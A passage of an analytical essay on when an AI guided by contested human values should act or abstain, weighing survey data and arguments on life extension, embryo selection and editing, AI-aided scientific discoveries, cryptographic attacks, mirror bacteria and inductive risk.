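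| McKeever | Is ageing a medical condition that science should actively try to treat? | 9% yes |

Guaranteed health clearly matters. When Donner and colleagues promised youth of only the mind or only the body, 65% chose to die at 85. But health can't explain the whole gap between the surveys, because Public Policy Polling also promised good health and only 17% wanted to live past 100. The answer choices probably explain much of the gap. Donner and colleagues offered nothing between 85 and 120, so anyone who hoped for 95 had to pick a number that was too low or too high. In their second survey, of 1,500 people, 74% wanted to reach 120 with good health guaranteed and 57% without that guarantee, a real difference but much smaller than the gap between the surveys.

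Public Policy Polling also introduced its questions in ways that favoured longevity research. Before asking about lifespan, the pollsters told voters that it had risen from about 55 to 80 years over the past century. Before asking about cellular ageing, they said that leading scientists had identified it as the root cause of nine of the ten leading causes of death. Support was weaker when voters were asked about priorities. Only 32% thought longevity should become the main focus of the National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of American medical research, and another 32% thought it should not.

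People may not want a treatment for themselves but still not object to others having it. In the Pew survey, 79% agreed that life-extending treatments should be available to everyone who wants them, though 51% thought the treatments would be bad for society and 41% thought they would be good. More than half (54%) had heard nothing about the subject. Those who had heard at least a little were almost evenly split, with 46% expecting a good effect and 47% a bad one. If disagreement from a sizeable informed minority makes a question contested, then living to 120 is contested in the United States. Research into ageing to prevent disease probably isn't, since only 9% oppose it. But the same drug could both prevent disease and extend life, so whether an AI treats it as contested might depend on how someone words the request.

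### The arguments against much longer lives

The deepest objection is to the aim itself. Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, argued in the essay *L'Chaim and Its Limits* that people take life seriously because it is short. In his view, knowing that time will run out gives them a reason to commit themselves to a marriage or a piece of work, and makes it possible to be brave. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes his plea to "resist the siren song of the conquest of aging and death".

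Defenders of longer life can answer that expecting to die at 80 is rarely why people fall in love at 30. Anyone who found a longer life empty could also stop taking the treatment. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* (2024) holds that neither side can show whether a life without ageing would be better or worse, and concludes that it isn't rational to devote ourselves to achieving one. If that is right, agelessness is neither clearly good nor clearly bad by human values, and a value-conservative AI would abstain. But this uncertainty is a weaker reason to refuse people 20 more healthy years, because many people have already lived years like those.

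In *Setting Limits* (1987), the bioethicist Daniel Callahan argued that medicine should respect a natural lifespan. By their late seventies or early eighties, he thought, most people have had the chance to work, love and raise a family. After that, doctors should relieve suffering rather than prolong life, partly because care for the old could otherwise take unlimited resources from the young. Slower ageing would answer much of the worry about resources, since a healthy 90-year-old needs less care and could work. It would also answer most of the physician Ezekiel Emanuel's essay "Why I Hope to Die at 75", which rests largely on the decline of mind and body. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, a 2025 reply to Emanuel, points to the rapid growth in research on the biology of ageing since his essay. But better health in old age would not answer Callahan's other claim, that a life can be complete.

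Longer lives could also let powerful people hold on to their positions. Francis Fukuyama warned in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that generations would stop making way for one another, which could slow political and intellectual change. There is some evidence for this from science. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found that after eminent life scientists died early, outsiders published markedly more in the dead scientists' fields, often drawing on different ideas, while former collaborators published less. Term limits and fixed retirement ages could partly replace death as a source of turnover, but the people in office would have to agree to them. Dictators would not, and in some countries only death has removed them.

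Two thirds of Pew's respondents expected longer lives to strain natural resources. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, and about 130 million are born. If all deaths stopped tomorrow, the population would therefore grow by about 1.6% a year, which is slower than in the late 1960s. What happened afterwards would depend on births. Suppose couples had 1.5 children on average, so that each generation was three quarters the size of the one before. Even if nobody ever died, the total could never exceed

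1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 4

times the size of the first generation. If couples had two children or more, it would grow without limit. The size of the population is a question of fact, but what to do about it is not. In the National Geographic survey, 20% of people would accept stricter limits on having children in exchange for lifespans past 120, and a quarter would accept none of the sacrifices on offer.

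In 2013, two thirds of Pew's respondents expected that only the wealthy would get the treatments, and in 2026 about two thirds of National Geographic's respondents worried that this could happen. This is a dispute about allocation, and the two treatments already compared suggest that it depends on the kind of medicine. Rejuvenation that required a transplant hospital, as the gene therapy for sickle cell disease does, could remain a luxury for decades, while a pill might become as cheap as generic lenacapavir. Withholding the treatment until everyone could have it would not extend any poor person's life. But a rich minority that lived twice as long could accumulate money and influence for twice as long, so even people who never wanted the treatment would have a reason to object. In the National Geographic survey, 62% thought governments shouldn't fund longevity research until everyone has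 basic healthcare.

### Long lives without a decision to have them

People might end up living to 150 without anyone having chosen it. Nobody would object to a drug that delayed dementia by five years, or to a better one a decade later that delayed heart disease as well. Gems argues that this process has no natural stopping point. Smallpox research could end once the disease was gone, but if slower ageing raised the average lifespan to 112 and the longest to 140, as one researcher has projected, people would still die of cancer and dementia in similar numbers, only later. There would be as much reason as before to delay those diseases further. Gems thinks treatment and enhancement are inseparable here, and that we should accept very long lives as a side effect of relieving suffering. He also calls ageing a disease, which the 2026 paper *Aging is not a disease* denies. As with deafness, calling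 it a disease doesn't by itself settle whether to treat it.

Kass, one of the fiercest opponents of life extension, and de Grey, one of its keenest supporters, agree that small gains in lifespan would lead to large ones. In a 2004 radio debate, the biologist David Sinclair said that Kass was raising a false alarm, because medicine could lengthen life by only about 30%. Kass replied that modest success tends to drive scientists to attempt much more. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) agreed with Kass, although he wants the result that Kass fears. The title refers to the point at which treatments improve so fast that people's remaining life expectancy grows by more than a year every year.

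Curing diseases one at a time would be a slow way to reach an average lifespan of 150. By the formula for years gained, medicine would have to prevent more than 99.7% of the deaths now expected at each age. Drugs that delay many diseases together are a likelier route, and the early ones may be as ordinary as metformin, a common diabetes drug. Ellison and colleagues applied the reductions in disease seen in a study of 41,204 diabetic men to Americans in general, and estimated that life expectancy would rise by 2.9 years. That is almost as much as Gandjour estimates a cure for cancer would add in Germany. Ellison and colleagues warn that metformin may do less for women and for people without diabetes. If it did work that well, few people would demand a public debate before doctors prescribed it.

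Under the narrow abstention rule, an AI could develop all of these drugs, because each would be meant to prevent disease. It would forgo little, and might eventually deliver most of Bostrom's 1,340 years without anyone asking for them. This is a problem for anyone who wants the rule to protect people from changes they have not agreed to, because people can approve of each drug without approving of the much longer lives that result. In the 2025 poll, for example, 76% of voters wanted lifespans to keep rising, but only 17% wanted to live past 100 themselves.

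The broad rule would require the AI to consider the wider effects and stop at some point. It would then have to withhold a better dementia drug because the patients would live too long, which would offend far more people than the long lives would. It would also have to decide what counts as too long, a question it was supposed to leave to humans. A workable compromise would be to let it develop treatments for the sake of health while openly forecasting how each would affect lifespans. Governments could then change pensions, retirement ages and terms of office as the forecasts came true. They would have some time, because nobody alive today has reached 120 and so nobody can turn 150 for at least thirty years.

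Pausing the treatments themselves until people agreed would do much more harm. People who died during the pause would never receive the benefit, whereas the case for an AI that abstains relies partly on the idea that abstention only delays it. If slower ageing could have postponed even half of the world's deaths, about 31 million people would lose the chance of a longer life with each year of waiting. Many of them would be old people who wanted the treatment, and some of the people holding it back would be young enough to wait.

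## Selecting and editing embryos

Adults can refuse a drug that slows ageing, but they had no say in the choices their parents made about them as embryos. Fertility clinics already test a few cells from an embryo for severe inherited diseases, and most people accept this. Some companies now use the same cells to predict a child's height or IQ, and others hope to edit an embryo's genes.

### Testing for one gene

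Suppose each parent carries one copy of the gene fault behind sickle cell disease. They are healthy, but each child has a one in four chance of inheriting two faulty copies and having the disease. In IVF, doctors collect several eggs, fertilise them and let the embryos grow for five or six days. An embryologist then takes a few cells from the outer layer, which would become the placenta, and a laboratory tests the gene. The clinic transfers an embryo that doesn't have the disease. If the couple has five embryos, the chance that all five have the disease is about one in a thousand.

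Some people object even to this. Anyone who gives embryos the moral status of people will oppose discarding the affected ones, and some disabled people see the test as a judgement on lives like theirs. Still, embryo testing is routine. By 2020, American clinics did some kind of genetic test in 40% of IVF cycles, most often to count chromosomes, according to *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction*.

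### Ranking embryos by score

Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on a person's height, IQ or risk of diabetes. Researchers compare the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people, estimate a weight for each variant, and add up the weights of the variants a person carries. The total is a polygenic score. A laboratory can calculate one for every embryo, and the parents can then choose the embryo with the highest or lowest score.

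The expected gain over an average embryo from the same couple is

gain = k × r × σ / √2

Here σ is the spread of the trait in the population (15 points for IQ), and r is the correlation between the score and the trait, so r² is the share of the variation that the score explains. Dividing by √2 allows for the fact that siblings differ less than strangers do. The number k measures how far the best of several random draws tends to lie above the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten, and only 3.24 for a thousand. For IQ, the formula gives these gains in points:

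| Share of variation explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 7.3 | 15.4 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 24.3 |

Independent estimates fall near the top of the table. Karavani and colleagues estimated the gain at about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). In most of the large families with grown children that they studied, the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest. In 2025 one of the researchers, Shai Carmi, told The Wall Street Journal that newer scores might add three or four IQ points.

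Companies have advertised much more. In 2025 Nucleus Genomics, a start-up backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, put up posters in the New York subway with the slogans "Have your best baby" and "IQ is 50% genetic". The second slogan refers to the share of IQ variation in a population that comes from genes, which is far larger than the share any current test can predict. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company's model projected a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos.

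That seems to be the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten embryos, which is twice the gain over an average embryo. It can hardly be the gain itself, because even a score that captured the full 50% would add only 11.5 points. On that reading, the parents would gain about 7 points over choosing at random, if the score does explain 19% of the variation. It probably explains less among siblings, because IQ scores partly reflect the homes that parents provide, and siblings share a home. Many couples also end up with far fewer than ten usable embryos. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, notes that professional organisations have called the start-ups' promises premature and reckless.

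Scores for disease can look more impressive. In *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) assumed that people fall ill when their combined genetic and environmental risk passes a threshold. Under that assumption, discarding only the embryos with very high scores barely reduces the child's risk, but choosing the embryo with the lowest score can reduce it substantially. For example, if a disease affects 1% of people and a score explains 7% of the variation in risk, choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos would roughly halve the child's risk, to 0.5%. A company could honestly advertise a 50% reduction, though about 200 couples would have to choose this way to prevent one case.

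In a test on adult siblings, the company Genomic Prediction reported reductions of 45% to 72% in the risk of type 1 diabetes. Results from real embryos are more modest. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* compared choosing embryos by breast cancer score with the usual method of grading them by appearance. The embryos chosen by the two methods typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and nobody knows whether that would affect a child's health. Choosing for one trait can also worsen another, since some variants linked to more schooling are linked to bipolar disorder.

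A value-conservative AI that refused to rank embryos for IQ would give up little today. About 2.6% of American babies are born through IVF. If all of them gained the full 7 points, the average IQ of their generation would rise by less than 0.2 points. The loss would grow if laboratories could make human eggs from skin cells, as they already can with mice, because a couple could then choose among hundreds of embryos. But the table suggests that going from ten embryos to a thousand would only about double the gain.

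### Changing the genes instead

Editing can give an embryo a variant that neither parent has, whereas selection can only pick from the combinations that two parents produce. In the 1997 film *Gattaca*, a geneticist shows a couple four embryos and tells them they could conceive a thousand times without getting such a result. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* points out that choosing from four ordinary embryos could not achieve that.

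The two techniques also differ in whom they benefit. Selection decides which child is born, so a child chosen for a low risk of diabetes would otherwise not have existed. On the person-affecting view, that child has gained nothing, although the parents may have. Editing changes an embryo that might have been born anyway, so it can benefit or harm the child.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to infect cells. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already wash his sperm to prevent him from passing it on. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and one twin kept a working copy of the gene. He Jiankui served three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

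Several companies now want to do this openly. Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, told NPR (2025) that her start-up, then called Manhattan Project, wanted to work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". She closed it and opened another, Origin Genomics, which limits itself to severe inherited diseases. By September 2026 it was testing its repair technology on cells (photograph in Iowa Public Radio's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, 2026). A rival, Preventive, argues that editing an embryo could prevent damage that treating a sick adult can't undo (Piquard, *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*, 2026). Bootstrap Bio has the wider aim of eliminating inherited diseases or enhancing desirable traits, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025).

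American law indirectly blocks all of them from starting a pregnancy. Since 2015 Congress has attached a condition to the FDA's yearly budget that forbids the agency to accept applications for trials involving heritable changes to an embryo, and no trial can lawfully begin without the FDA's agreement. In 2019 a House subcommittee chairman dropped the condition and then agreed to restore it, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). Representative Nita Lowey complained that the condition shut out every application regardless of merit.

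In June 2026, the House passed a 2027 budget bill with the same condition (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). A stopgap law extends current spending to 11 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*), so whether the ban continues depends on what Congress passes next. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly allowed it.

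For single-gene diseases, the bans do little harm, because selection works for nearly every couple. Editing is needed only when every embryo would be affected, for instance when both parents have sickle cell disease. The bans could do more harm for common diseases. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher et al., 2025) modelled the effect of changing about ten variants for each disease and predicted that a 10% lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes could fall well below 1%. The model assumes that scientists know exactly which variants cause the disease and can change them all safely, which they can't yet do. If AI made this possible, the largest benefit of editing would be a lower risk of common diseases, which nearly everyone wants, though many people oppose editing embryos to achieve it.

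### What people say they would accept

Pew Research Center asked 2,537 American adults in 2018 whether changing a baby's genetic characteristics was an appropriate use of medical technology or took it too far. It asked people in 20 places around the world similar questions in 2019 and 2020. In Britain, the Progress Educational Trust, a fertility and genetics charity, commissioned a poll of 2,233 adults in 2022 about editing embryos. Furrer and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,400 Americans about polygenic screening instead.

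| Survey | Approval for health uses | Approval for traits |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, United States | 72% to treat a serious disease present at birth; 60% to reduce the risk of one later in life | 19% to make the baby more intelligent |
| Pew, median of 20 places | 70% and 60% for the same two uses | 14% for intelligence |
| Progress Educational Trust, Britain | 53% to prevent a severe condition such as cystic fibrosis; 36% for a milder one such as asthma | 20% to choose features such as height or eye colour |
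| Furrer and colleagues, United States | 77% for physical illness; 72% for psychiatric illness | 36% for behavioural traits; 30% for physical traits |

In every survey, people were more accepting of selecting or editing embryos for disease than for other traits. India was an exception among the 20 places Pew surveyed, with 64% approving of editing for intelligence. But opinion about disease is less settled than the table suggests. When Pew asked people in the same 20 places about research on gene editing in general, a median of 63% called it a misuse of technology.

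About a quarter of Americans oppose even the most popular use of embryo editing, so an AI under the broad rule could not edit embryos for any purpose. Some opponents may object only because they think editing is unsafe, and better evidence could change their minds. Under the narrow rule, the AI could edit embryos to prevent disease but not to raise intelligence, if it could tell the two apart.

### The line between therapy and enhancement

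People usually distinguish therapy, which restores a sick person to normal, from enhancement, which improves on normal. *Distinguishing Therapy and Enhancement* (2002), a staff paper of the President's Council on Bioethics, gives a practical reason for wanting such a line. Rejecting a technology outright because someone might misuse it would mean losing real medical benefits. But the Council, under Leon Kass, concluded in *Beyond Therapy* (2003) that the line could not settle what is right.

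One of its reasons is that "normal" is hard to define. Height and intelligence vary continuously, and people of average ability may feel as disadvantaged beside the gifted as people of low ability feel beside the average. The Council asked whether growth hormone is therapy for a child with genetic dwarfism but not for a boy who is merely short and unhappy about it. If doctors raised short people to average height, people who used to be average would be short and could ask for the hormone too. "Normal" is even harder to define for psychological traits, since there is no sharp line between shyness and social anxiety disorder.

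The Council also argued that the distinction is a poor moral guide. Some treatments that restore a lost function are questionable, such as one that kept 60-year-old men playing professional ice hockey. And wanting to concentrate better is not wrong just because the person who wants it is healthy. The Council preferred to ask directly what makes a use of biotechnology good or bad. That approach may suit a philosopher, but it is little help to an AI that is supposed to stay out of those questions.

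The line between treatment and enhancement can be useful even though it is blurred. Insurers pay for treatment and mostly refuse to pay for enhancement, although they argue about cases near the boundary. An AI could use the same line, acting on clear cases such as cystic fibrosis and leaving doubtful ones to people. It could do this because people disagree much more about enhancement than about treatment, without judging enhancement to be wrong.

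The hardest case for this approach is lowering a healthy person's risk of disease below the normal level. Some people inherit a variant that disables PCSK9, a gene that helps control cholesterol, and they have far less heart disease than average. Giving an embryo that variant would treat no illness and would leave the child better protected than most people, so by the usual definition it is enhancement. But so is vaccination, which gives healthy children resistance they would otherwise lack. He Jiankui's edit was also meant to protect healthy children from disease, and critics condemned him mainly for taking reckless and needless risks with the twins.

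One solution is to count anything aimed at a recognised disease as medicine, even if the result is better than normal. Most people seem to think this way, since 60% of Americans approved of reducing a baby's later risk of disease. But people with higher childhood IQs also tend to live longer. If part of that link is causal, a company selling IQ scores could call them preventive medicine on the grounds that raising intelligence helps prevent early death, and it would have a strong incentive to do so. An AI would have to consider what parents are mainly paying for.

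### Keeping the knowledge and refusing the use

The discovery of protective PCSK9 variants led to cholesterol drugs that regulators approved in 2015 and that adults can take or refuse. Minikel and colleagues (2024) found that drugs whose mechanism has genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed in development as those without it. An AI that avoided human genetics because of embryo selection would therefore give up much of ordinary medicine's potential gains, probably far more than it would lose by refusing to rank embryos.

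The two uses are only partly separable. A drug developer needs to know what a particular gene does, whereas an embryo score needs only a long list of correlations. An AI could study mechanisms and decline to build scores for height or IQ. But both kinds of research draw on the same genome databases, and once researchers publish the correlations, anyone competent can turn them into a score. Similarly, a cheap way of making eggs would help people who can't have children and also give other couples many more embryos to rank.

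Drugs aimed at the same genes are also a substitute for editing. If adults could lower their risk of heart disease with an occasional injection, an AI's refusal to edit embryos would deprive people only of the extra protection that comes from having the variant since birth. Some people would never get the injection, though.

### Parents who would rather not

Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that start-ups such as Herasight put pressure on parents to help their children compete from the beginning of life, even though companies present embryo scores as a free choice for each couple. For example, suppose a college admits the top tenth of applicants by IQ alone, and half of the applicants gained 7 points because their parents chose among embryos. Those applicants now have about a 14% chance of getting in, and the others have about 6%. Parents who disliked embryo selection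 and didn't use it have seen their child's chance fall from 10% to about 6%. If they give in and everyone selects, each child's chance goes back to 10%, but every family has paid for the tests.

This example exaggerates the waste, because intelligence does more than help people beat others. A cleverer generation might cure more diseases or run its governments better, which would benefit even children whose parents had refused. Height is closer to a pure contest, since a child gains little from being taller if everyone else is taller too. Protection from disease creates hardly any pressure of this kind, because one child's lower risk of diabetes doesn't hurt other children. This may explain part of the gap in the surveys.

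Meyer and colleagues (2023) asked 6,823 Americans to imagine a free and safe service that slightly raised a child's chance of attending a top college. About 38% said they would probably use embryo scores for this, and 28% said the same of gene editing. People were more willing to use such a service if the researchers told them that most others were using it.

D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Lower prices would reduce that unfairness but put more pressure on parents to select embryos, because they could no longer cite the expense as a reason not to. An AI that refused to rank embryos would not remove the pressure, since companies already sell the scores. Parents who want to avoid this pressure need a rule that also binds other parents, but such a rule would take the choice away from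 couples who want it.

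## Scientific discovery, from mathematics to cryptography

An AI that refuses to rank embryos can still study human genetics, even though drug developers and embryo-screening companies draw on the same knowledge. Most findings have more than one use, but few cause disputes. In 2026 an AI's proof about matrix multiplication drew almost no objections. AI hurricane forecasts drew complaints about electricity use, AI agents' discovery of an enzyme system started an argument over credit, and an attack on a new kind of encryption raised the question of what to publish. The strongest reaction concerns a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules, which nobody has made yet.

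This order largely follows how much a finding lets some people affect others without their agreement. A theorem about arithmetic gives nobody that power, but an attack on encryption could expose strangers' messages, and a living organism could spread to people who had never heard of it.

### A theorem and a storm forecast

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers constantly multiply matrices in graphics, engineering and AI. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications for two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns each. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about *n*^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. By 2024 researchers had lowered the best known upper bound to about 2.371.

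In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November it released a proof that no method can do better. Maier (2026) explains the proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If a faster method existed, it could be used to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually be smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem, so the faster method can't exist. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

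For grids with 10,000 rows, and ignoring constant factors, the schoolbook method takes a trillion steps, while a method with exponent 9/4 takes a billion and one with exponent 2 would take a hundred million. The theorem won't make ordinary computers faster, because it describes how the work grows as grids get ever larger. People did argue about accuracy. In October OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts, none of them formalised, after a sign error came to light. That dispute was about facts, and all sides wanted the error found.

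Hurricane forecasting affects far more people, and hardly anyone objects to its aim. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model predicts storms three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted landfall on the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin. An extra day gives people more time to board up windows, move hospital patients and leave.

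The main complaint is about wider effects. Developers plan to power many new American data centres with natural gas, which worsens climate change and so makes hurricanes stronger and wetter. Taken literally, the broad abstention rule would therefore stop an AI from forecasting storms or doing anything else that uses a data centre. A workable version would count only the effects a particular project adds. A weather model adds little, because once trained it needs much less computing per forecast than a physics-based model.

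### Who discovered the enzyme system?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its AI, Claude, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a previously unknown system in viruses that infect bacteria. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, then picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on the best 20. One combined a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. This layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

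Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why an AI might notice what other software misses. An ordinary search program sorts sequences by features listed in advance, so it misses an oddity that isn't on the list. A human expert would spot the oddity but can't read billions of sequences. Claude looked at the DNA directly and saw the repeats. Laboratory tests then showed that the repeats appear as separate pieces of RNA when one of these viruses infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. As of October nobody knew what the system does.

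Mario Rodríguez Mestre told CNN that his unpublished work described the same patterns and was "essentially the same finding", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He had used Claude while completing a doctorate in Copenhagen and kept dissertation drafts on a private Claude account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the company suggests. Anthropic denies having learned from his conversations. Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post, which the head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed, arguing that finding odd repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what they do.

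This dispute is about allocation, but it differs from deciding who gets a scarce drug because the enzymes will be equally useful whoever found them. An AI could publish a full record of what people told it and leave the credit to them. Even so, Mestre says he has stopped using Claude altogether, and if other scientists conclude that their drafts might help a rival, they will share less with AI and get less help from it. Money could also make the dispute much worse. Two rival groups of scientists and their institutions spent more than a decade fighting over the patents on CRISPR gene editing. This system might become a similar tool, or it might turn out to have no use.

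### When a proof is also an attack

Lattice cryptography protects messages with a geometry problem. A lattice is a regular arrangement of points, like the corners of stacked boxes but in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the lattice point nearest to a given spot is extremely hard without a secret description of the lattice. Governments are adopting the method because a large quantum computer could break the older systems that now protect most internet traffic.

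On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found on these systems. According to The Record (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, three of them support the security of some kinds of lattice system and one describes a new attack. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. To see roughly what that means, compare two ways in which the work could grow with the size *n* of a problem:

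exponential: 2ⁿ  quasi-polynomial: n^(log₂ n)

At *n* = 1,024, the first gives 2^1,024 steps, which no computer will ever finish. The second gives 2^100 steps, which is still enormous, but its step count grows far more slowly as the problem gets bigger.

In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two American standards built on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advises everyone to keep moving to the new systems. NIST, which sets those standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

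The argument for publishing is that cryptographers trust a system only after skilled people have tried and failed to break it. An AI that refused to look for attacks could never give them that assurance. Publication also tells users to switch before somebody less scrupulous finds the same weakness. The argument against is that replacing encryption takes years, and a spy can record messages today and read them once an attack is good enough. That same week, some discoveries were published and others were not. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency distinguished Anthropic's papers from other, still unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use. The unpublished discoveries had led American officials to urge a faster switch, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

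An AI that has found an attack can't stay out of this dispute, because keeping quiet is one of the two positions, but it can leave the choice to people. Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker first and publish after an agreed delay. The cryptographers' assessment is dated the same month as papers that came out on the last day of that month, which suggests that Anthropic had shown them the work beforehand. Deciding whom to tell is harder, since an intelligence agency might prefer using a weakness to having it repaired.

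### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Life uses one form of each almost exclusively. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates and some who had been working towards a mirror cell, asked their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Adamala and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against such a bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. If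 it escaped and found enough to eat, it could spread through the environment, and nobody would have a reliable way to remove it. They thought building one would take at least another decade, though faster research could shorten that.

The benefits would be modest by comparison. Mirror-image molecules could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues want that chemistry to continue. By the time scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025, few defended making a mirror organism, and the disagreement had moved to the steps before it. Some would stop before making a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Others reply that a mirror ribosome would be very useful for making drugs and is still a long way from a living cell.

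Mirror life is an awkward case for an AI that watches for disputed values. The ultimate purpose of making a mirror bacterium is better drugs or a better understanding of biology, which nobody opposes. The bacterium is only a method, so the narrow abstention rule would let an AI build it. Even the broad rule might miss the danger, because people on both sides think a worldwide plague would be terrible and disagree only about how likely one is, which is a question of fact. Requiring clear approval under human values would stop the AI only if a small chance of catastrophe counts as a reason to doubt that approval. Designers would do better to give the AI a separate rule against grave dangers than to rely on people disagreeing about them.

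### How much evidence is enough

A rule against grave dangers needs a threshold, and evidence alone can't supply one. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we need much better evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

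A mayor deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane faces this problem in a simple form. Let *p* be the chance that the storm hits, *C* the cost of evacuating and *L* the harm that evacuation would prevent if it did hit. Evacuating is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If evacuating a city costs $200 million and would prevent $2 billion of harm in a disaster, the mayor should order people out once the chance of disaster passes 10%. If the possible harm from mirror life were a million times the benefit, creating the organism would make sense only if the chance of disaster were below about one in a million, and no laboratory knows how to show that the chance is that low. In both cases the probability is a question of fact, but how much the harm matters depends on values because it includes lost lives.

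Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) and showed that the same choices arise long before anyone states a conclusion. Her main example is a study of rats fed dioxin, a toxic chemical. Three groups of pathologists examined slides of the same rat livers, in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline. Counting them as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and supports stricter regulation. Leaving them out spares industry the cost of that regulation but may expose the public to harm. Douglas concludes that scientists should consider such consequences when they decide how much evidence to demand, but she doesn't think they may treat wanting a result as evidence that it is true.

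Defenders of the *value-free ideal* accept that values influence which questions scientists study and which experiments they may ethically perform, but they want to keep values out of the judgement about whether a claim is true. Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people act on them. Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) gives a democratic argument for the ideal. Scientists are unelected, and if their findings already contain their own views about acceptable risk, they have made part of a decision that belongs to the public. Betz thinks they can avoid this by stating openly what they are unsure of.

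Weather forecasting comes close to what Jeffrey had in mind. DeepMind's model can produce 1,000 scenarios for each storm. If the hurricane hits a particular county in 120 of them, the forecaster can report a chance of about 12%. A mayor whose threshold is 10% will evacuate and one whose threshold is 20% won't, and neither needs the forecaster's opinion on what to do. The model learned from thousands of past storms, so people can check whether events given a 12% chance happen about 12% of the time.

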